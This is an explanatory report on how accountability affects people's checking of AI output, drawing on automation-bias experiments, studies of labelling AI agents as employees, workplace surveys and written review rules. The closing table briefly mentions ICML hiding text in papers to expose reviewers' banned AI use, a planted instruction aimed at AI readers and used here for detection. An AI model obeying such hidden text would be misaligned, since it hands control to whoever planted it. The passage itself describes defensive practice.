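In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US federal managers, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He added that for accountability to help, people must also respect the audience and not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

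Lerner and Tetlock argue that people who have to justify themselves look for a position they can easily defend. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can agree with it. If they have already committed themselves, they can look for arguments that they were right, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. If they can do neither, they have to anticipate objections, which makes them examine their own reasoning.

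When the claims reviewer is told she is accountable could therefore matter a great deal. If she learns on Monday that she will have to explain her decisions, she can check that week's drafts more carefully. If she isn't told until Friday, after approving 200 drafts, she has a reason to defend those approvals and to approve the next similar draft.

Accountability can make ratings less accurate when reviewers already know a supervisor's opinion. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's job performance, and half of them heard that a supervisor had already given the interviewer a bad rating. Women who knew the supervisor's view and also expected to be accountable gave harsher and less accurate ratings. Accountability without that knowledge did not lead to more complex thinking, although the researchers had expected it to.

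A reviewer usually knows what her manager thinks of the AI. Having to explain her decisions to him could lead her to approve more drafts if he has championed it, or reject more if he dislikes it. Patil and colleagues raise a related doubt about the laboratory evidence for process accountability. Participants in those experiments rarely knew which procedures the evaluator considered good, so they had to satisfy any reasonable critic. Companies tend to have official procedures, and staff can satisfy the company by following them, even when the procedures are poor.

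Their other concern is that tone could explain some of the apparent benefit of process accountability. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have signalled respect, while many of those under outcome accountability only received a score or a bonus. Even changing "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain" turns a request into a demand.

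### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

The classic experiments on accountability and automation began in the 1990s and used much simpler systems than today's AI. In work done partly for NASA, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied two forms of automation bias. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

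In *Automation*, Skitka measured both kinds of error among 80 students on simulated flights. The students steered with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map and watched four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

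| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students did better overall with the aid, despite the bias. Judging from the figures, they gave about 11 more correct responses because of the aid when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. If they had relied on it in the same way however often it failed, they would have given fewer correct responses overall with the aid than without it once it failed on roughly a fifth of events.

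Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain these errors. Students followed most of its wrong instructions even though they estimated its reliability at under 82% on average, below its true 94%.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested accountability in a similar simulation. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that participants had to justify their strategies and their results. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, verified the automation more often, and performed better on the whole task. Because participants had to justify both strategies and results, the experiment can't show whether process or outcome accountability produced these effects.

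Cummings worries that automation weakens people's sense of accountability because they feel the machine is in charge. People also tend to put in less effort when they share a task with a group, and they may treat a computer as a member of that group. Cummings therefore suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision. By that reasoning, adding a second reviewer to every insurance claim could make both reviewers less careful.

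### Why the pilots did not respond

The same researchers also tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that those who felt more accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern across two groups of participants.

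This pattern is weaker evidence than the students' response to accountability, because the researchers didn't control which pilots felt accountable. A conscientious pilot may feel accountable and check the instruments without one causing the other. And even if the feeling improves checking, the researchers didn't find a way to produce it.

A researcher's instruction may also have added almost nothing to the accountability pilots already feel, because they answer for safety every working day. A psychology student in a simulator starts with no such duty. An insurance reviewer whose manager already audits her decisions might respond more like the pilots, and a new employee more like the students.

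When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they often "remembered" seeing signals they had expected but that never appeared. A company therefore can't rely only on reviewers' own accounts to find out whether they checked a draft.

### A warning about errors worked better than a notice of responsibility

Later experiments are just as mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated the difference. This suggests that accountability helps most when the aid is often wrong. However, with two levels of reliability and two of accountability, each combination had only about 13 students.

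In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied a task much closer to reviewing an AI's drafts. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, supposedly with AI. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had missed. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening more detailed pages about each applicant.

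Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors, so it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
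|---|---|---|---|
| Most detailed applicant pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning significantly increased some kinds of checking, including both kinds in the table, but the notice of responsibility did not significantly increase any. The second result fits poorly with Lerner and Tetlock's account, because the notice came before the decision, concerned the participants' reasoning, and named no audience whose views they could guess.

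The participants did take in the notice. They scored 3.5 on a five-point scale when asked whether they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible, compared with 2.6 for those given basic instructions. But the software's records don't show significantly more checking. Like the pilots' false memories, this suggests that how careful people say they were is a poor guide to what they did.

One explanation is that the warning made errors seem likely, while the notice made them seem more important. As in the earlier models, even an accountable reviewer has little reason to check ratings that she believes are almost always right. If this explanation is right, the insurance company should tell its reviewers how often the AI's drafts are wrong and on which kinds of claim, as well as who is accountable for the drafts.

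The experiment can't rule out a useful effect of the notice. In the first task, the 95% confidence interval for its effect ran from about four fewer detailed pages to eight more, which includes an effect as large as the warning's. Also, nobody's job was at stake, and the researchers never asked the promised questions.

Neither message led to significantly better choices, though the warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did. All three groups chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, so they had little room to improve. People who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, but they may have been more diligent to begin with.

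Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found almost the reverse of the notice's effect. Forty people played a simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the scores they and the automated partner achieved, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The second group's belief could itself have changed how they played, so the expected interview may not explain the whole difference.

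Wilkins found only two earlier published studies of accountability with automation, and no evidence on how long the effects of accountability last. Most experiments take less than a working day. A reviewer who is told once, at a training session, that she is accountable may have stopped thinking about it after reviewing several hundred correct drafts.

### Public officials

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes an experiment on another mistake people may make, following an algorithm mainly when its advice matches their stereotypes. The researchers call this selective adherence. Before participants made their decisions, the researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that they would be accountable. The conference abstract describes the design but reports no results.

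Their earlier work suggests that officials may have little bias for accountability to correct. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports no evidence of automation bias in any of three experiments. Selective adherence appeared in the second, with 904 participants, but not in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. The third took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to check childcare benefits, which may have made officials more cautious.

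Other research also finds less automation bias among people doing their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that suited their jobs. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six, which mostly used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But experts also know more about the task, so accountability may not explain their better results.

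### Experiments with current AI

Automation bias persists with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The report also notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability.

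In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested something close to outcome accountability with an AI assistant. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles that tempt people into a quick but wrong answer. They could consult the assistant, and did on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give sometimes right and sometimes wrong answers. In the first experiment, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

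In the third experiment, participants had an incentive to answer each puzzle correctly and learned immediately whether they had. They were far more likely to override the AI's wrong advice, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). But wrong advice still reduced their accuracy.

Participants received the incentives and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The feedback could have worked like the warning in the hiring experiment, by showing people that the AI makes mistakes. An insurance reviewer rarely gets such feedback. She may learn that a refusal was wrong only months later, when the policyholder appeals, and she may never learn about wrong refusals that nobody challenges. Being paid for right answers also differs from having to explain a decision to someone, so the experiment doesn't directly replicate the cockpit studies.

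### Careful checking can hide non-use

Most of these experiments gave people a tool and measured how carefully they checked it, but not whether accountable people would choose to use it. If the insurance company made its reviewers answer for errors in the AI's drafts, seven of ten might check the drafts more carefully, while the other three might stop opening them. An experiment that showed everyone the draft would record the more careful checking but miss that some reviewers would have stopped using the drafts.

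Counting only automation errors could make ignoring the aid look like success. A student in Skitka's simulator who always ignored the aid would have followed none of its wrong instructions and missed almost none of the unannounced events, but would also have given about 11 fewer correct responses to the other events. In the 2000 experiment, accountable participants improved on the whole task, so they probably weren't just ignoring the aid. The hiring experiment can't show whether accountability would lead people to avoid the tool, because everyone had to work through the dashboard.

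Accountability could plausibly make people rely on AI less. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla reason that more accountable people think more critically and so pay more attention to an adviser's imperfections. Since people tend to judge algorithms more harshly than humans for errors, a good but imperfect record might do less to encourage them to use an algorithm when they are more accountable for the decision.

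*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), a registered trial, comes closer to testing this. Participants forecast demand for products, most of them with an AI's advice. Some are told that they are responsible for the AI's errors, and others are told that a separate analytics team is responsible. A second experiment will test the effect of who bears the blame separately from the effects of performance monitoring and of users' ability to challenge the AI's output. Each experiment is due to include about 400 people, and the trial is scheduled to run until December 2027.

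The main measure is the weight a participant puts on the AI's advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI's forecast − first forecast)

If someone first predicts sales of 100, sees the AI's forecast of 140 and settles on 120, the weight is 20 / 40, or 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its forecast. A lower weight among people responsible for the AI's errors would suggest that accountability discourages reliance. The researchers will also compare the forecasts with actual demand, which can show whether the advice participants set aside was good or bad. But participants in the AI groups receive the advice automatically, so even this trial can't measure how often reviewers would choose not to open the tool.

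## How the AI's role and the review task are defined

Even without telling reviewers that they are accountable, a company can influence how they check an AI's work through the role it gives the AI and how much work they have to do after finding an error. Some companies now list AI agents (AI systems that can act on their own) on their organisational charts alongside human staff. In an experiment with managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no significant difference on average to how well they reviewed its documents. However, managers whose own companies list AI agents on their charts did review the documents less well.

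### An AI tool or an AI employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 23% said their company listed AI agents on its org charts. About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to review five documents in 20 minutes. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets, all with planted errors.

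The researchers randomly divided the managers into three groups. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee on their team, and the third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same for everyone.

The main measure of accuracy combines recall, the share of planted errors a manager caught, with precision, the share of her flags that were right:

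accuracy score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a manager who caught half the errors and was right about three quarters of her flags would score 0.6, or 60 out of 100.

| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with AI employee | Company lists AI agents: AI tool | Company lists AI agents: change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (out of 100) | 48 | 0 | 44 | −7 |
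| Planted errors caught | 41% | 0 | 37% | −7 |
| Asked for a second review, with a stake | 46% | +3 | 50% | +22 |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 | 51% | −9 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 | 19% | +8 |

In the full sample, managers reviewed the human employee's drafts no better than the AI tool's. None of the changes for all managers is statistically significant at the 5% level. The accuracy estimate is fairly precise, as its 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about four points.

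Among managers whose companies list AI agents, the AI employee label lowered the accuracy score by 16% (7 points from a baseline of 44) and raised requests for a second review by 44% (22 points from a baseline of 50). These managers also assigned less accountability to themselves and more to the AI. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet. People usually blame themselves for a spreadsheet mistake, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think that Steve had made the mistake.

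Other accounts give different figures. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors in a study of over 1,200 people, but doesn't mention that the result comes from a subgroup. Over 1,200 managers took the survey, but only 857 returned for the experiment, 813 of them passed an attention check, and the researchers could score the reviews of 713. The 18% may refer to the share of errors caught, which fell from 37% to 30% in the paper's March 2026 version, a drop of about 19%. The 16% refers to the combined score, and HCAMag reports the same figure from a July version.

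### How strong the subgroup result is

If 23% of the managers in the experiment came from companies that list AI agents, as in the survey, this subgroup had only about 190 people, or just over 60 per label. Based on the paper's standard errors, the label's effect on them differs clearly from its effect on other managers for second reviews (p ≈ 0.004) and accuracy (p ≈ 0.03), but only marginally for the accountability they assigned to themselves (p ≈ 0.06).

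It is also unclear whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the results. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment reported in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* just before it began. The public part of the registration listed the main outcomes but not the subgroup, and the full analysis plan is not public.

Even if the effect is real, the charts may not be the cause. The researchers assigned the labels at random but didn't control which companies listed AI agents, and those companies tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by company size, industry or daily AI use. This makes those factors a less likely cause but doesn't rule out other differences between the companies.

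The comparison by company size also raises doubt about the mechanism. At companies with up to 1,000 employees, the AI employee label moved about 5.5 points of accountability to the AI, but managers there reviewed just as accurately and did not ask for more second reviews. Managers can therefore see the AI as more accountable without checking its work less.

The labels also came with different background stories. Managers in the AI tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those assigned ALEX-3 read that it had been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3's work less because they assumed it had a good record.

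### Whether a second review makes up for a weaker first one

Wiles told HCAMag that the managers who asked for more second reviews were "just kind of kicking it down the road". The managers may also have realised that they had missed a lot of errors. The researchers had expected most managers to want a free second review, as nearly all did, so they had also planned a version in which managers could win or lose reward tickets. A manager who requested a review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors, but lost three if she had caught more than half. Since managers caught only about 40% on average, requesting a review was often the right choice. In the subgroup, the AI employee label increased the share of managers who chose correctly by about 17 percentage points.

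The extra reviews could make up for the weaker first ones. Suppose the company grants every request and the second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors. With the AI tool label, first reviewers catch 37% of errors and half of the work gets a second review, for a total of about 49%. With the AI employee label, first reviewers catch 30% but 72% of the work gets a second review, and the total is again about 49%. The company would catch no more errors but would pay for 22 more second reviews for every 100 first ones. The total would be lower if second reviewers were less careful because a colleague had already checked the work.

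### Willingness to adopt AI

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, said in Fortune (2026) that companies that call their AI an employee often hope staff will accept it more readily. The label did not increase managers' interest in adopting AI in the experiment. In the AI tool group, 89% of managers said they would like to adopt AI tools, and the share was about two percentage points lower in the AI employee group, a difference that is not statistically significant. The label did increase the share who would be comfortable managing an AI employee, from 58% to about 69%.

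These results are weak evidence of whether the label would reduce non-use. Most of the managers were already keen on AI, so their answers could become only a little more favorable, and saying they would like to adopt AI is different from using it. The experiment also gave them no choice about whether to use the AI.

Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that treating AI agents as employees also erodes professional identity and trust. The evidence for this is correlational. In the survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate were more optimistic about it but also more worried about their jobs. In the experiment, the label had no significant effect on worries about job security.

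### When reporting an error means fixing it

If the insurance company required its reviewer to rewrite every letter she rejects, she could end up rejecting fewer bad drafts, even though the duty sounds stricter. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a similar requirement in the data-labelling experiment that the International AI Safety Report summarises.

The 2,784 participants each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to mark it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves. When a figure was wrong, half of the participants only had to mark it, while the others also had to enter the right one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

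Participants who had to enter the correct figure marked fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics.

The heavier duty therefore led to more missed errors and fewer false alarms, but overall accuracy did not fall. This could still be a bad result for the insurance company, because if the reviewer misses a wrong refusal, a policyholder may not get the money the company owes her, while a false alarm may only take up a few minutes of a colleague's time.

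One possible reason is that extra work makes people wait until they are more certain before they report an error. Suppose the reviewer loses 100 if she misses an error and c if she reports one, and that she faces no penalty for a false alarm. If she thinks the draft has a probability q of being wrong, she reports it when

100q > c

If reporting a draft means clicking a button, which costs her 5, she reports every draft she thinks is more than 5% likely to be wrong. If she has to rewrite the letter, which costs her 30, she reports only drafts she thinks are more than 30% likely to be wrong, so she would approve one she thinks is 20% likely to be wrong. She would make fewer correct reports and raise fewer false alarms, as happened in the experiment.

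The extra work can also discourage her from looking for errors. Suppose 3% of the drafts are wrong, and a check takes 1 unit of effort and catches half of these. Each check then saves her, on average, blame equal to 1.5 units of effort, so it is worth doing. If she also has to spend 40 units rewriting each bad draft she finds, the average saving falls to 0.9, and she is better off not checking.

The experiment can't show whether participants looked less carefully or noticed errors and let them pass. Offering some participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was only £0.75.

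Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could judge the AI's output while another corrects it. In the claims office, the reviewer would mark the wrong fact and a colleague would rewrite the letter. The researchers didn't test this arrangement, and it would add work because the colleague would also have to read at least part of the file.

### Passing the check to the recipient

People can also avoid checking an AI's output by sending it to someone else. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* Among other things, they asked what employees considered good and bad practice when a colleague used AI on work that reached them. Judging from the percentages in the paper, about 990 people gave a usable answer.

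Of these, 630 (64%) expected colleagues to read and verify AI-assisted work before sending it. Another common complaint, from 187 people (19%), was that colleagues saved time by leaving recipients to check claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the work. One respondent described colleagues who had an AI review his code instead of reading it themselves, though he could have asked an AI to review it without them.

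Fourteen people objected specifically to labels that ask the recipient to verify AI-generated text. One wrote that it was "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" A sender who uses such a label is honest that the text hasn't been checked, but the recipient never agreed to check it and may not have the time or knowledge to do so.

These answers come from a single technology company. They show that some recipients feel they are doing other people's checking, but not how often this happens or how much time it takes. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a separate survey of US desk workers in which 38% said they had received poor AI-generated work, sometimes called "workslop", and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

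A request to verify could still help if it reaches the right person. In the hiring experiment described earlier, a warning that similar systems make errors led people to check more. But suppose the insurance reviewer sends her manager a refusal letter for a large claim, marked "AI-generated, please verify". The manager may assume that she has compared the letter with the file and that he only needs to judge whether the decision is reasonable. If so, neither of them opens the plumber's report.

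A more useful note would list what the reviewer had checked and what she had not. She could write, for instance, that she had compared the dates and amounts with the file but couldn't tell whether the leak was sudden. Choudhuri and colleagues propose a similar summary, which would also name the person accountable for the work and the action the recipient needs to take. They suggest an AI could draft it for the sender to confirm and complete. This would save time, but a sender who doesn't read the AI's work might not read the summary either.

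### What a review duty has to specify

To be workable, a review duty has to settle at least five things before the work begins. The evidence for them is uneven.

| What to specify | Example in the claims office | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The named person | One reviewer answers for checking the draft, and one manager answers for how the AI is set up | Reasoning |
| What she checks, and against what | The facts against the file, and the cited clause against the current policy | Some evidence |
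| The time allowed | Enough to open every relevant document | Mostly reasoning |
| The authority to reject | She can stop a letter without her manager's approval | Reasoning |
| The cost of reporting an error | She marks the wrong fact, and a colleague rewrites the letter | Experimental evidence that the cost matters |

**A named owner.** Wiles told HCAMag that every AI agent should have a human owner who is responsible if it does something wrong. The experiment didn't test this, and telling reviewers they are accountable has had mixed effects on checking. Naming an owner would at least settle who has to act on a problem. The owner and the reviewer may need to be different people, since the reviewer can't see some errors, such as the outdated policy wording.

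The choice of reviewer may also matter. *Bias in the Loop* measured some participants' attitudes to AI and found that the more sceptical ones were more accurate. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to leave all the checking to the people most enthusiastic about AI.

People in the same experiment caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, even though every screen showed a summary of them. The errors were in different tables, so other differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap. Still, the results suggest that giving reviewers the rules may not be enough if they don't know how to apply them. The insurance company could ask any trained reviewer to compare dates with the file, but might need a specialist to decide whether an unusual exclusion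 applies.

Neither experiment tested the effect of giving reviewers more time. Managers in the organisational chart experiment all had a 20-minute limit and caught about 41% of errors. After controlling for participants' other characteristics, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants were more accurate, but without those controls the correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

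The main reason to specify review time is that the checks may not fit into the reviewer's week. If a proper check takes 15 minutes and she receives 200 drafts a week, checking alone takes 50 hours. In a 40-hour week, she has to skip or rush some checks, whatever the policy requires. Even protected time may not be enough. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* advises companies to reward oversight explicitly because professional norms alone can't sustain people's attention when the AI rarely fails.

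**The authority to reject.** A reviewer who can only comment on a draft may be held accountable for a letter she couldn't stop. In the Microsoft survey, 165 people objected to colleagues who accepted an AI's answer without challenging it. They evidently expect people to overrule an AI when necessary, but the survey can't show whether formal authority makes people more likely to do so. The company could still require a manager's approval for large payments, as long as the reviewer can hold the letter until the manager has considered her objection.

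**The effort of reporting an error** has the strongest support, because Beck and colleagues randomly varied the work that followed a report. A company could reduce that work or make approval take similar effort, for example by asking reviewers to record the page that supports each fact. Recording pages would add about 17 hours of work for every 1,000 claims if it took one extra minute per file. Reviewers might also copy page numbers from the AI's draft without checking them.

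Making reports easier to file will probably produce more false alarms, so the person who rewrites the letters also needs the authority to restore a correct draft. Requests for a general second review need some limit, since nearly every manager in the organisational chart experiment asked for one when it was free. The company could require the reviewer to write down her specific doubt, which takes little effort if she has one and makes it harder to pass on a file she hasn't read.

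## How organisations and laws assign review duties today

Many workplaces use AI without deciding who checks its output or who is responsible for its errors. Companies, conferences and governments that have written rules usually name someone who must check the output, but they often do not require a record showing whether that person did. The rules also differ on who is liable for mistakes. For example, providers of AI coding tools make their customers liable, while the maker of an AI that diagnoses eye disease accepts liability for diagnoses that no doctor reviews.

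### Workplaces where little is assigned

Managers in a Wharton study said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI goes wrong at work, according to Bramwell's *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (2026). The finding appears to come from the annual survey behind Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), published in October. For the first time, the report compared leaders' views with those of entry- and mid-level employees.

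*Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (Business Wire, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,416 people at US companies. It found that 67% use AI agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let the agents act autonomously. If both figures have the same base, about three quarters of those who use agents keep a person involved somewhere, and someone has to decide what that person checks.

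Leaders were also more likely than employees to say that employees receive adequate AI training (78% compared with 56%). A manager who thinks everyone already knows how to check an AI's work may see no need to define the check.

Companies with a chief AI officer reported stronger returns than those that had added AI to an existing executive's job (58% compared with 24%). Creating the post may help, but companies that already earn more from AI may also be more likely to create it. Having a chief AI officer also doesn't settle who checks a particular letter or budget.

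In an Asana survey reported by Startups Magazine, 20% of workers said they would blame the person using an AI agent if it failed, 18% would blame the IT team and 9% would blame whoever created the agent. Another 39% said that nobody is responsible or that they don't know who is. Only 10% of organisations had a clear ethical framework for agents, and 9% reviewed the agents that employees made. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Asana sells work-management software and has a commercial interest in showing that companies need more structure.

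Doubt about who is to blame could deter people from using AI, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who didn't know how harshly her manager would treat an AI-assisted error. But a worker can have this doubt and still use AI every day. Researchers have mostly used interviews to study how workers respond to it.

### Software engineers who worry but keep using AI

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began to adopt AI. The company promoted the tools heavily. It appointed "AI ambassadors" and gave staff an "AI maturity model" for assessing their own use.

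The interviewees described heavier mental work, doubts about their professional identity, and what the researchers call accountability anxiety. Pressure to adopt the tools and unclear rules about their use made all three worse. Checking was tiring partly because engineers who hadn't written the code had to work out how it functioned before they could take responsibility for it.

An earlier study that Alami and colleagues cite found that when a colleague reviews an engineer's code, the team is jointly accountable for it, but when an AI reviews it, accountability shifts towards the individual engineer.

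Despite the anxiety, Alami and colleagues found little evidence that the engineers opposed AI. Where use remained limited, the main reasons were compliance restrictions, tools that suited some roles better than others, and the difficulty of experimenting while keeping up with normal work. None of these involves engineers avoiding AI for fear of being held responsible, but a compliance restriction could reflect the same fear at a higher level if the company or its client forbids a useful tool because nobody wants to answer for a leak.

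The researchers recommend clearer rules, less measurement of individuals' AI use, and recognition of checking as real work, but they didn't test these measures. Almog's experiment is relevant to the second recommendation, because freelancers used AI less when an evaluator could see how often they relied on it. At the Danish company, by contrast, staff were under pressure to use AI, since those who used it too little could look immature. An engineer there might open the tool to meet expectations and then redo the work by hand.

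### Small businesses that check before release

In small companies, the person who uses the AI often also deals with the client. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, by Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Most of these workers had begun using AI on their own initiative, without a formal programme that might have assigned review duties.

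They told the researchers that producing a draft was rarely the hard part. Before sending it to a client, they had to make sure they could defend it. The researchers call this "release work". They checked drafts against the standards of their field, looked for real sources when the AI's references failed, and did not use AI for some tasks.

Much of the extra work came from local details. The AI got local institutions and regulations wrong, handled local languages and accents poorly, and produced unconvincing images of African people and places. Workers rewrote the text, added more instructions, replaced the sources or tried another tool. When fixing a draft took more work than it saved, they stopped using the AI.

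Giving up on using AI can be the right decision. Suppose a worker needs 60 minutes to write a proposal herself. The AI produces one in 5 minutes, but she spends 20 minutes checking it and 40 correcting local details, for a total of 65. Writing it herself is faster even if no client would blame her for an error, so her decision doesn't count as non-use.

The refusals to delegate are harder to classify. A worker might keep a client's legal document away from AI because the AI gets Kenyan law wrong, or because she fears losing the client over a mistake she could have made herself. Abdulhamid and colleagues conducted the interviews between July and October 2023, when AI systems were much weaker. Today's tools might remove the first reason, but the second would remain because the same people still answer to the client.

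### Employees searching for HR answers

In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues studied employees looking up their company's rules on matters such as leave. The employer, a technology company with over 300,000 staff, had added AI-generated answers to a new HR search system while keeping the old system available. The researchers used search logs, a survey of 25 employees and interviews with ten.

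Employees moved between the two systems instead of switching to the new one. In the interviews, they said they built trust in the AI's answers by checking sources, comparing systems, and asking colleagues or HR when in doubt. But in the survey, 13 of the 25 respondents said they never or rarely clicked on the sources in an AI answer. Nineteen said they would rephrase the question if an answer was poor.

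The survey included too few people to show how common checking is across the company. The interviewees' general descriptions of careful habits also need to be compared with a record of actual checking, because they may check sources only for important questions. They may also be more careful than other employees, since some had helped launch or support the system.

Ali and colleagues attribute uneven use mainly to how well the system suited people's jobs, languages and experience. It worked best for office staff who knew the organisation and felt confident with digital tools. A factory worker who can't easily open the system, or who gets a poor answer in her language, may avoid it even if she doesn't fear blame, so assigning accountability differently wouldn't help her.

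### What interviews can show about non-use

Interviews are good for discovering that a motive exists but much worse for measuring how common it is. If one employee in ten avoids AI for fear of blame, a random sample of 21 employees has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. But even if none of the 21 had that fear, it could still affect up to about 13% of the workforce, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

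Real interviewees are also not a random sample. The small-business workers already used generative AI, so the study would have missed anyone who avoided it completely. The HR interviewees included volunteers from the survey, who may have had stronger views than their colleagues.

An interviewee can also explain why she set a draft aside but usually can't show that the draft was good, and establishing non-use requires both. A researcher would have to keep the AI's output and have someone else judge it. Almog could judge the AI's output because he knew the right label for each image. The evidence can also be hard to combine. In the HR study, the researchers couldn't match what the surveyed employees said with what they had searched for, because the search logs came from six countries, including Egypt and Pakistan, and the survey covered six others, including Germany and the United States.

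Reports of extra checking may also be unreliable, because the pilots described earlier remembered signals that had never appeared, and people choosing job applicants felt responsible but did not check significantly more.

In the interviews, the engineers and small-business workers described continuing to use AI but spending more time making its output safe to sign. Most of the experiments did not capture this response, because they made participants look at the AI's output or let them only accept or reject it. If the response is common, fear of blame may reduce the time people save with AI more than it reduces how often they use it.

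### Written rules in four fields

Some organisations and governments have put review duties in writing. The table compares five sets of rules, including those of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in AI research. None of the evidence on these rules isolates their effect on how much people use AI.

| | Who checks | Who answers | What record there is |
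|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, a coding tool | The user under the terms, though the product can approve some changes | The user | An approval, without the reasoning behind it |
| ICML 2026 peer review | The reviewer | The reviewer, whose own paper the conference can reject | Hidden text that can expose banned AI use |
| Acne prescriptions in Utah | Physicians, less closely as the pilot proceeds | The schedule of checks leaves this open | Approvals at first, then later reviews and samples |
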